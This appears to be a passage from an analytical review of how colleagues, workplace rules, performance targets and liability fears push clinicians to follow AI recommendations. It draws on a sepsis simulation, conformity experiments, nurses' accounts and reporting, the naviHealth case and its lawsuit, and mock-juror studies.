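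The bigger problem is that doctors saw a graph of the range of doses that physicians in Boston had prescribed for similar patients, which wasn't really advice. It gave no single dose to follow, and nobody would be disappointed if they ignored it. A doctor who already had a dose near the middle of the range in mind had no reason to change it. The AI gave one number, and the researchers had deliberately chosen nine of the 24 patients because its dose of at least one drug differed from what clinicians had done. If the AI's dose was further from their own, doctors could have trusted their peers just as much as the AI and still changed their dose less after seeing the graph.

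A fairer test would present the same advice as coming from either an AI or a person. Gaube and colleagues did something like this with chest X-rays in another 2023 experiment, which the Imperial paper summarizes. Expert readers were more confident when the advice was labelled as AI, but no more accurate. This is a small point in the AI's favour, though an on-screen label is a poor substitute for advice from a colleague at the bedside.

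In the vignette experiment, prescriptions also varied more from doctor to doctor when the advice was above the usual dose and less when it was below it, whether the advice came from peers or from the AI. Perhaps some doctors follow a high recommendation while others refuse it. If so, a system that recommends unusually high doses would cause more disagreements between colleagues on a ward, and more occasions for one to try to persuade another.

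### When a colleague sides with the AI

Few experiments seem to have given practising clinicians AI advice and varied whether a colleague or supervisor endorsed it. The sepsis simulation comes closest, but it had no control condition for the nurse's challenge.

The most precise evidence comes from people who were not doctors. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, paid 60 Americans recruited online to play an assistant physician. The patient had either appendicitis or diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel. The participant learned one symptom, which pointed to the right disease two thirds of the time, and saw diagnoses from one to three human or AI advisers. Each adviser had separate information about the patient and was also right two thirds of the time. The participant then chose a disease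 and said how likely it was to be correct.

Because every clue is twice as likely to be right as wrong, each one should double the odds of the disease it points to. The researchers estimated how much weight people actually gave each kind of clue, where 1 is the correct weight. It was 1.41 for the participant's own symptom, 1.00 for a human adviser and 0.87 for an AI adviser. If the AI contradicts the symptom, the odds in favour of the participant's own diagnosis are then

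2^(1.41 − 0.87) ≈ 1.45

or a probability of about 59%. If a human adviser sides with the AI, the odds become

2^(1.41 − 0.87 − 1.00) ≈ 0.73

or about 42%. (Both figures leave out a slight general preference for one of the diseases.) So for the average participant, one colleague who agreed with the AI was enough to tip the balance. This wasn't excessive deference, since someone who weighed all the clues correctly would have gone from 50% to 33%, which is also a drop of 17 points.

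But that calculation is right only because the advisers had separate information. If a nurse is only repeating the dose the AI recommended, a physician who treats her agreement as further evidence is counting one opinion twice. The experiment can't show how often people make this mistake, because none of its advisers copied another.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the lower weight for AI to social influence, arguing that people want the approval of other humans and that the human and AI advisers were equally accurate. They also suggest that participants may not have believed the AI was as accurate as they had been told. The results of a second experiment, with 50 people, fit this second explanation at least as well as the first. In that experiment, the advisers varied in accuracy, and the screen showed each one's accuracy in every case. Participants gave human and AI advice the same weight,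 0.30. They followed a majority of three about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the lone dissenter and a little over 30% of the time when it was less accurate, whether the majority was human or AI. Since the advisers were only pictures on a screen, neither experiment provides much evidence about the effect of a real colleague's approval or annoyance.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating sepsis patients from past records. For one patient, a chart ranked five treatments by the AI's estimate of their value and used colour to show how often other clinicians had chosen each. One participant had wanted to restart a vasopressor but gave fluid instead after noticing that very few others would have done the same. Four participants found it reassuring to see what others had done. Three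 worried that it would steer novices towards common mistakes, including one who was "highly suspect of what other people do".

Junior doctors may welcome seeing peer and AI suggestions together more than consultants do. In the Imperial vignette experiment, doctors in training rated the usefulness of this display at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for consultants. Juniors also have the most to lose if both suggestions are wrong in the same way.

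### What colleagues think of clinicians who use AI

A physician may follow or refuse an AI's recommendation because of what colleagues would think, even if they say nothing. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured how clinicians judge physicians who use AI. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, each read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. The physician used no AI, relied mainly on generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT), or used it only to verify a decision. The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill out of 7.

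Clinicians gave the physician who used no AI a score of 5.93, the one who used it to verify 4.99, and the one who relied on it 3.79. Their ratings of competence were almost identical to these scores. Yet they thought generative AI was somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and more so if a hospital had customized it (4.96).

If these attitudes are typical, expected disapproval should make physicians less willing to follow AI advice. A nurse who argues for the dose an AI recommends would then be going against the general opinion among clinicians, which might be one reason so few physicians gave way in the simulation. The expected disapproval would also give physicians a reason to refuse AI advice even when it is good.

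However, Yang and colleagues didn't include a physician who received a recommendation and rejected it. A colleague who admires a physician's independence in working without AI might still think it reckless to overrule a system that the hospital has bought and that everyone in the room can see. The 276 participants were also volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, and opinions may have changed since 2024 as the tools have become more familiar.

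*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes an experiment that includes the missing comparison. Participants, including German physicians, judged a fictional physician who had either accepted or rejected advice from a hospital's routine AI tool. However, the experiment was about malpractice liability, and in every version a cancer patient came to harm after the treatment. It therefore doesn't cover how badly colleagues can think of a refusal before anyone is harmed.

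Some physicians may feel that the AI itself is judging them. In the 2026 trial of advice on complex sepsis cases, Sivaraman and colleagues quote a participant who spent longer on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". This was one comment among several hundred. The feeling was useful in this case, but it could make a less confident physician give in to the AI's advice.

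### What physicians looked at after unsafe advice

A physician who disagrees with an AI's recommendation can read the explanation on the screen or go back to the patient's chart before deciding. The Imperial team tried to find out whether physicians in the sepsis simulation did either.

The physicians wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two pointing at their eyes. The researchers used the recordings to count fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 physicians. Festor and colleagues see no evidence that this biased the sample, but only 6 of the 19 were senior, compared with about 15 of the 19 whose data are missing. The eye-tracking results therefore mostly describe junior physicians.

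After the recommendation appeared, physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 960 times when the advice was unsafe and 700 times when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues analysed the same recordings and found that fixations on each surface in the room lasted at least 135 milliseconds on average, so the extra 260 fixations add up to at least 35 seconds of looking. Physicians did not look significantly more at the explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient when the advice was unsafe. Festor and colleagues conclude that physicians showed no outward sign of trying to work out what was wrong with the recommendation.

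The finding about explanations is less certain than it sounds. Nagendran and colleagues report an average of 94 fixations on explanations after unsafe advice and 75 after safe advice, and acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference reliably. These averages are probably for each of the four explanations, in which case the explanations together received about 76 of the 260 extra fixations, a minority but not a negligible share.

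Physicians also had little reason to study the explanations, because the researchers showed the same four for each patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A physician treating the 84-year-old woman with the urinary infection saw the same justification for a noradrenaline dose of 0.75 as others saw for 0.09, so the explanations couldn't have helped that physician spot the error. Every physician saw explanations in every case, so the experiment can't show whether explanations make people more or less likely to reject bad advice.

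Other evidence gives designers little reason to expect explanations to help. In the vignette experiment, adding an explanation to the AI's dose made almost no difference to what doctors prescribed. The explanation listed the five measurements that made the patient most typical of their AI-assigned group, but gave no reason for the particular dose. Several doctors said that it made no physiological sense. The Imperial papers also cite an experiment outside medicine in which both good and poor explanations made advice more influential, and another in which explanations failed to stop clinicians from following bad antidepressant recommendations.

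An explanation from the AI might even help a colleague argue for an unsafe dose. One of the four explanations in the simulation was the AI's prediction of how the dose would change the patient's risk of dying soon. The nurse could have read this prediction off the screen, and a prediction that the dose made the patient more likely to survive would have been a better argument than any line in the nurse's script.

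### What gaze can and cannot show

Eye tracking records where a physician looked and for how long, which she may not remember accurately, and it doesn't depend on her opinion of the tool. Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians rated the explanations fairly useful overall (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but those who rated an explanation highly didn't look at it more. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by whether people say they like them.

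Gaze can't show what a physician was thinking. A long look at an extreme dose may mean disbelief, a search for some justification, or the beginning of a change of mind. The number of fixations had no clear relation to how far physicians moved towards the AI's dose. People usually blink less when they concentrate, but these physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's advice and explanations and 12 times a minute while looking at the chart, monitor and patient. They may therefore have looked at the AI's advice for a long time without concentrating hard.

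Physicians who didn't look back at the chart may still have reconsidered the case, since they had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and could compare the recommendation with what they remembered. Physicians might well have gone back to the chart more often if the errors had been less extreme.

The researchers measured physicians' gaze on the chart, monitor, patient and AI screen, but not on the nurse. They therefore can't tell whether physicians glanced at her for reassurance when they saw a strange dose, or avoided looking at her when she objected.

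### Accepting part of the advice

The 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* often followed only part of the AI's advice. Each treated one patient without AI and three with recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. For both fluid and vasopressor, they chose whether to start or increase treatment, reduce or stop it, or make no change. The researchers had selected cases in which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

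Clinicians who saw the AI's recommendation matched it on both treatments 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who hadn't seen it. The AI's influence appears to have been wider than this difference suggests. The researchers also coded what the clinicians said as they decided, and found that the AI had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions. Clinicians adopted its whole recommendation in 12 decisions and part of it in the other 15, so counting only full acceptance would miss more than half of the decisions that the AI influenced.

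Half of the clinicians worked this way, which the study calls negotiation. One followed the advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another agreed with a small dose of noradrenaline but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Of the other twelve, seven ignored the AI throughout, three took each recommendation whole or not at all, and two accepted at least part of every one. Clinicians negotiated more readily when the patient seemed stable. One would have given fluid but was comfortable following the AI's recommendation because it was "a coin toss anyway".

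Explanations again changed clinicians' opinions of the AI more than their decisions. Clinicians rated the AI almost a point more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed which measurements it had based its assessment on, but they agreed with it about as often as before. They saw the versions in a fixed order, so some of the increase in ratings could have come from getting used to the tool.

Whether partial acceptance is safe depends on the options physicians are given. In the 2026 trial, physicians who adjusted a single poor recommendation often arrived at a good treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues also gave some physicians a list of two or three options, and these physicians adjusted less. They chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% when they had no advice, and the increase was no smaller when the options were poor. People seem to feel freer to change a single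 recommendation than to depart from a list.

The nurse's low success rate in the sepsis simulation also leaves out any partial acceptance. The nurse argued only about whether to stop the AI's dose, and Festor and colleagues report no new prescription after the argument. A physician who still refused 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline but raised her own dose from 0.10 to 0.30 to satisfy the nurse would have counted as resisting completely, even though the patient would get three times the dose she had thought right. On a ward, a colleague is more likely to suggest such a compromise than to insist on the full amount, and it is easier to accept because neither person has to admit being wrong. Asking each physician to prescribe again after the argument would have detected any such change in dose.

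## Reports of pressure to follow AI at work

No one in the sepsis simulation could lose their job, and the nurse could argue using only three prepared remarks. At work, clinicians also face pressure from protocols, supervisors and performance targets. Most of the evidence about these pressures comes from journalists, unions and lawsuits, so it matters who gave each account and what they wanted to achieve.

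### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of a clinician refusing to act on an AI alert. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The hospital's protocol was to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses during a shift, told him to do so.

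When Hart examined the woman, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a tube for connecting her to a machine that does the work of failing kidneys. Her body couldn't get rid of extra fluid, so a large dose might end up in her lungs. Hart explained this, but the charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert. He refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

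The Associated Press had published a shorter version in March 2025, which the Indianapolis Business Journal ran as *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. In that version, the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, and there is no mention of dopamine. A patient can have both, but Scientific American describes the dopamine as a replacement for fluids, so at least one account is wrong or incomplete. In both accounts, the physician avoided the large, fast dose that Hart objected to.

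The accounts also differ on what the charge nurse said, and therefore on whether AI was a source of the pressure on Hart. In the Associated Press version, the charge nurse told Hart to follow the standard protocol, while in Scientific American's, the charge nurse gave the AI alert as the reason.

Both versions seem to rest on Hart's account, and neither quotes the charge nurse or the physician. The hospital told Scientific American that it couldn't comment on a specific case, and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, lists the alert's developer as unknown and uses the article's publication date because nobody has reported when the event happened. No panel has reviewed the case. The evidence that the fluids would have been unsafe is Hart's judgement and a physician's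 apparent agreement with it.

### Whether the alert, the protocol or the charge nurse pressed him

The alert indicated only that the woman might have sepsis, and it may have been right. Her low blood pressure is consistent with sepsis, but neither account reports whether she had an infection. If she did have sepsis, a correct alert led to an instruction that could have harmed her.

Under the protocol, staff were to give fluids in response to the alert. The accounts don't give the dose, but at the international guideline's 30 millilitres per kilogram, a 60-kilogram woman would receive 1.8 litres. A protocol like this saves time, which matters in sepsis, because staff can begin treatment without debating each patient, but somebody has to notice the patients it doesn't suit.

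Once Hart had found the catheter, the charge nurse could take it into account, unlike the alert or the protocol, but still insisted on following the protocol. Scientific American describes a screen that prompted urgency and a protocol that turned the urgency into an order. That is a fair description of how the dispute began, but the pressure continued after Hart raised a good objection because the charge nurse kept insisting.

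The same argument could have happened without AI. An experienced nurse who heard about the woman's blood pressure might have suspected sepsis and started the same protocol. The AI system probably made the dispute more likely by producing a diagnosis before anyone at the hospital had examined her, and by giving the charge nurse more than a hunch to cite. If she did have sepsis, though, a more accurate alert wouldn't have prevented the dispute, but an exception for dialysis patients in the protocol might have.

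Hart was also lucky that the physician, whom he had not called, was within earshot. He never persuaded the charge nurse, and nobody knows how long he would have held out if the physician had not been there. His case is good evidence that a supervisor can press a clinician to act on an AI alert after hearing a specific clinical objection, but weaker evidence that clinicians can withstand such pressure.

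### A blood test at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, complied with an alert she thought was wrong, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article retold in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, but Beebe was sure the algorithm hadn't allowed for his leukaemia. As she understood the hospital's rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for a test, which came back negative. The blood draw carried some risk of infection and could add to his costs.

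UC Davis described its rules differently. It said it recommends the protocol but doesn't require it, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only when they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. A nurse who has to contact a physician before skipping a test needs something very like permission, and one who isn't sure what counts as blatant has a reason to be careful. The written rules may also have been permissive while the nurses believed they were strict. In that case, the nurses' belief would matter more, because they would act on it.

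A blood test is much less dangerous than an overdose of fluid, and a negative result doesn't prove that the test was a mistake. People with leukaemia are prone to serious infections, so testing them for sepsis can be sensible even when the result will probably be negative. The case is useful mainly because Beebe did something she believed was wrong without a colleague having to argue with her. An experiment that counted only successful attempts at persuasion would not have counted her decision.

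Beebe, who is also a union representative, told Scientific American about a subtler pressure. In 2023, UC Davis tried the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks vital signs. When she and other nurses questioned it, she felt that managers saw them as resistant to technology. A nurse with that reputation may hesitate to dispute the next alert. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

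Some rules require nurses to check the patient after an alert but leave them free to disagree with it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told the magazine that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet staff must evaluate every one. He objects that this takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. If his estimate is right, the other half are real, so checking them all is reasonable where there are enough nurses. Kaiser Permanente said that its care teams make the decisions.

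### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

The most detailed reporting on performance targets is about naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 and has since renamed. The company manages rehabilitation for patients with Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's insurance for older people. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, published four investigations of naviHealth in 2023, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces them. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

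NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier ones and predicts how many days the patient will spend in a nursing home. Case managers, who are mostly nurses and therapists, follow the patient's progress. They can approve a longer stay or refer the case to a company physician, who decides whether to stop paying. The AI therefore recommends a discharge date rather than a treatment, but a patient who can't pay for more care may have to go home once the company stops paying.

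The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder. On the 17th day her insurer, a client of naviHealth, stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The judge ruled on payment, not safety, but few workplace reports include any independent review.

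According to the internal documents, naviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, the company narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so any one patient could stay longer, but each extension left less time for the others. One case manager told STAT about a caseload of 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had that prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and a 1% margin would be about 4.6 days. A single case of pneumonia could use up that margin, though patients who left early would create some room.

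Former employees said that missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline or dismissal. The only one named is Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist the company fired in spring 2023. Lynch said she was fired for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including that target, so her dismissal doesn't show that deviating from the algorithm was enough to get someone fired. She also described a 78-year-old patient who couldn't yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom.

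NaviHealth also gave case managers a training document with a script for disputes. If a nurse at the nursing home said that a patient wasn't safe to leave, case managers were to reply that the prediction came from comparison with similar patients around the country. The suggested question was "Why would this patient be any different?" The sepsis simulation used a similar line about the thousands of patients the AI had seen. A company spokesperson said that the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question can do that if the case manager is free to act on a good answer.

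UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not use the tool, or give employees incentives to use it, to deny care. It said physicians make every denial according to Medicare's rules. A spokesperson added that the 1% target was one of several measures, used company-wide data and didn't apply to any individual patient's care.

Much of this is compatible with what the former employees described. A case manager can approve more days but can't refuse them, so a target could shorten stays just by making her reluctant to approve. A physician would then make the formal decision on a case that the case manager might otherwise have approved. Some employees also said that physicians overruled them when they recommended a longer stay, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. In reply to complaints about one physician, a supervisor conceded that the physician "isn't necessarily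 reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said that it trains its physicians to read all the documents.

The case managers covered by one internal presentation met the target early in 2023 but went over it by the summer. The threat of discipline therefore didn't produce complete compliance, although the figures don't include extensions that case managers wanted but never requested. Not all of the former employees blamed the algorithm. Several found it helpful for understanding patients' needs, and one supported the aim of getting people home sooner, where they usually want to be and are less likely to catch infections. They objected to the company treating a prediction as a deadline.

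### The lawsuit over the algorithm

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. A judge has since dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. The main question now is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A finding that managers improperly pressured their staff wouldn't settle that question by itself.

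In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026), UnitedHealth Group argued that performance targets for its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, its term for case managers, were irrelevant. The company said that coordinators use nH Predict to plan for patients' discharge and to help schedule reviews, but that only its roughly 122 physicians can deny coverage, and that they don't rely on the tool.

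The court disagreed. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) described documents about the coordinators as "directly relevant" and required UnitedHealth to produce those on evaluation, pay and discipline since November 2017. The order does not decide whether the tool determined anyone's coverage. It cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using the new contractor and the algorithm at the same time, the increase can't show how much either contributed.

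These documents could be much better evidence than interviews. They might show how many coordinators the company disciplined, and whether it treated people who exceeded the target differently from the rest. But they probably won't record all of the pressure. UnitedHealth told the court that managers' notes are not part of personnel records and that informal reprimands may not appear there. A manager's remark about a coordinator's numbers could influence the coordinator's next decision without appearing in her file.

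The case was still in pretrial preparation in August 2026, so neither the reporting nor UnitedHealth's denials had been tested at trial. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) had given the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence.

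### Surveys of nurses who disagree with AI

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and Becker's Hospital Review reported the results in 2023. Of the nurses surveyed, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. So about 7% of all the nurses surveyed reported such a prompt and could not override it, and another 8% needed permission to do so.

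A larger survey by the same union reached 2,300 nurses. American Nurse, a nursing magazine, reports that 69% of those in workplaces where AI heavily directs care said it routinely contradicts what they know is right, and that most can't override it. The 69% figure excludes nurses in other workplaces. The survey also doesn't establish whether the nurses or the AI were right when they disagreed.

The union has an interest in these results because it wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI and to be protected from discipline when they disregard the AI's advice. The Associated Press reports that the union has helped to organize more than 20 demonstrations. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes striking nurses in New York with signs such as "Ask for a real nurse". The answers may still be true, but the union chose the questions, and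 alarming results would support its campaign.

How the union recruited its respondents may matter even more, but Becker's Hospital Review does not describe it. A union can most easily reach its own members, and those who are angry about AI have more reason to reply. If nurses who had received a harmful prompt were three times as likely to answer as those who hadn't, a result of 24% would correspond to a true figure of about 10%.

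American Nurse reports that the consulting firm McKinsey, whose clients include companies that buy and sell AI, surveyed 7,200 nurses and found that 61% can't trust what AI suggests. Those clients would not welcome this result, so bias in their favour probably doesn't explain it. But the result doesn't show that nurses are pressured to follow AI, since a nurse can distrust a tool that she is free to ignore.

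Even with better recruitment, the override questions would measure only what nurses are allowed to do. A nurse without permission to override the AI may refuse to follow it anyway, as Hart did, and one with permission may still follow it. Neither union result gives the share of nurses who followed a recommendation they thought was unsafe.

### The cases nobody reports

The stories that reach the public are not a representative sample of nurses' experiences with AI. Hwang (2024), an article in the union's magazine, ends by inviting readers to email their stories about harmful AI, which leaves out nurses whose alerts have been useful.

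The biggest gap in these reports is cases where clinicians comply without objecting. Kathy Dennis, a nurse at a Dignity Health hospital and a board member of the California Nurses Association, described pop-up messages that appear when a nurse is late with a task such as giving a drug. She warned that a nurse who doubts her own skills might obey such a prompt simply because it comes from a computer (Merrilees, *Sacramento nurses call for safeguards against AI-based technology in hospitals*, Sacramento Bee, 2025). Dignity Health did not directly address questions about the messages. A nurse who complies has no dispute to report, and if the patient is unharmed she may never learn that the prompt was wrong. Even Beebe's case is unusual, since people don't often tell a newspaper that they gave in.

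These reports also lack cases of the opposite error, in which a nurse overrides a correct alert and the patient is harmed. Such cases must exist, but unions have little reason to publicize them, and hospitals may prefer to keep them private. Stories in which the clinician is nearly always right and the AI nearly always wrong are therefore weak evidence of how often clinicians should defer to the AI.

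These accounts show that pressure to follow AI exists outside the laboratory. The accounts of Hart's supervisor, Beebe's approval rule and naviHealth's targets differ enough that they are unlikely all to be misunderstandings. Internal documents from naviHealth also support the claim about its targets, so that claim does not depend on memory alone.

### How rules differ from a colleague's argument

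The nurse in the simulation spoke after the physician had refused the dose, so the physician could respond with facts about the patient, even if the script didn't take them into account. A case manager's target is set before she opens the file, and facts about one patient don't change it. She may never request the extra days, even without anyone trying to dissuade her.

This affects how researchers should count failures. In the formula used earlier, f + (1 − f) × p, a colleague's persuasion affects only p, the share of refusals that someone reverses. Targets and approval rules can also raise f, the share of clinicians who accept the recommendation without being urged. If an approval rule raised f from 17% to 40% and p stayed at 6%, the total failure rate would rise from 22% to about 44%. The 40% is invented, since no study has measured the effect of such a rule.

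Rules also put pressure on clinicians who know that the AI is wrong. Beebe didn't have to believe that her patient had sepsis for the rule to affect her. She only had to decide whether to contact a physician and risk a reprimand. Teaching nurses about the algorithm's weaknesses would do little for someone in her position, but letting them skip the test and record a reason might help a lot. Clinicians quoted by Becker's Hospital Review also warned that people penalized for overriding AI will come to rely on it more.

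In practice, pressure often combines rules with arguments. Hart's charge nurse could cite a protocol, which made the instruction harder to dismiss than a colleague's opinion and more like the orders in the obedience experiments. A rule also makes it easier to keep insisting, because the person insisting doesn't have to defend the treatment itself.

An employer can change a rule quickly, but making clinicians better at resisting a persuasive colleague would probably take longer. Until November 2023, naviHealth had a separate set of restrictions on which requests for rehabilitation its front-line reviewers could approve. Managers then told the reviewers to drop the restrictions and use more of their own discretion. STAT noted that federal scrutiny was increasing, while the company attributed the change to an internal review. One employee found the sudden freedom bewildering after working for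 so long with "our hands" tied.

Hospitals could measure the effect of rules with records they already keep. A hospital that requires a physician's approval to depart from a sepsis protocol could drop the requirement in half of its wards, chosen at random, and compare how often nurses override the alerts. Clinicians who didn't know which wards had dropped the rule could then review the cases to judge whether each alert was right. If nurses in the wards without the rule overrode more of the wrong alerts but no more of the right ones, the rule had been keeping nurses from acting on good judgement. If they overrode more of both, the hospital would have to weigh the harm from unnecessary treatment against the harm from missed sepsis.

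## Fear of legal blame as a reason to give in

A clinician who goes against an AI recommendation may have to answer to the patient's family as well as to an employer. One of the nurse's three arguments in the sepsis simulation was to ask what would happen if the family saw that the team had gone against the AI. Nobody knows whether this persuaded either of the two physicians who gave in, but in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's.

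If the nurse's argument is wrong, a hospital could counter it by explaining the law to its staff. But if the argument is right, that explanation would give physicians a selfish reason to allow a dangerous dose.

### How courts judge a refusal

To win a negligence case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A breach is care that falls below the accepted standard, so refusing a computer's advice isn't a breach in itself. American courts traditionally judged a physician's care by what other physicians customarily do, though some now ask what a reasonable physician would do.

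English law is similar. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service, and its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* states that two older judgments still govern cases involving AI. Under *Bolam*, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, although *Bolitho* allows a court to reject that opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis.

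A physician who refuses an eightfold overdose of noradrenaline is in a strong position under any of these tests. Experts would testify that they would have refused it too, as most of the physicians in the simulation did. A physician who gave the overdose would have to find experts willing to defend it. The tests help less when the AI recommends a dose that is only somewhat high, because respectable experts might support either decision.

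A colleague's encouragement isn't much of a defence either. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), an interview study of physicians, describes one who had testified in a malpractice case. The defendant, another physician, had consulted another provider and departed from professional guidelines, and was liable when the patient was harmed. The interviewee thought that departing from guidelines on an AI tool's advice would carry the same risk. A physician who let the nurse talk her into the AI's dose would therefore have little defence in pointing to either of them.

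A clinician can accept or refuse an AI's advice, and the advice can be good or bad. None of these four combinations normally leads to a negligence claim if the patient is unharmed, because such a claim requires an injury.

| AI recommendation | Physician follows it | Physician refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Harm is less likely. If it happens, her decision is easy to defend. | Harm is more likely, and the family can point to the advice she refused. |
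| Unsafe | Harm is more likely, and the family can say that she trusted a computer over her own judgement. | Harm is less likely. If it happens anyway, the family can still point to the AI's advice. |

The nurse's warning is about the last of these, an unsafe recommendation that the physician refuses. The warning is plausible because sepsis kills many patients who receive good care. Suppose the physician refuses the overdose, the 84-year-old woman dies of her infection two days later, and her family finds the AI's recommendation in her records. They could sue, but they would have to prove that the refusal caused her death. That would be hard if the recommended dose would probably have harmed her.

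Legal writers disagree about whether physicians are safer following the AI or keeping to the standard of care. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports an older analysis that physicians are protected from liability as long as they follow the standard of care, and so should use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. *Explainability matters* (2025) concludes that, from a purely legal perspective, following the machine appears safer. The two positions conflict when the AI recommends something unusual.

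### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested these positions on potential jurors. In March 2020, they gave a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI tool that had all the relevant regulatory approvals. The tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 milligrams every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 milligrams). Her physician either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose.

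The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356. The results were much the same with everyone included.

A later experiment, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used the same story in 2023 with 1,202 American adults. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

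| AI's advice | Physician's decision | Dose given | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | accepts | standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard dose | rejects | nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | accepts | nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | rejects | standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |

The bottom two rows are the closest to the sepsis simulation. In 2020, participants judged a physician slightly more harshly for rejecting an AI's recommendation of a fivefold dose and giving the standard dose than for following the recommendation. This result supports the nurse, and it is alarming for anyone who assumed that ordinary care would protect a physician.

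But the gap was small in 2020 (0.54 points) and had nearly disappeared by 2023 (0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 in favour of accepting to 0.14 in favour of rejecting). The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank, from 1.90 points to 0.71. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* presents its results as a successful replication, which is fair for the overall pattern but not for the size of the effect. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the later survey's more explicit instructions to think like a juror may have made them more careful.

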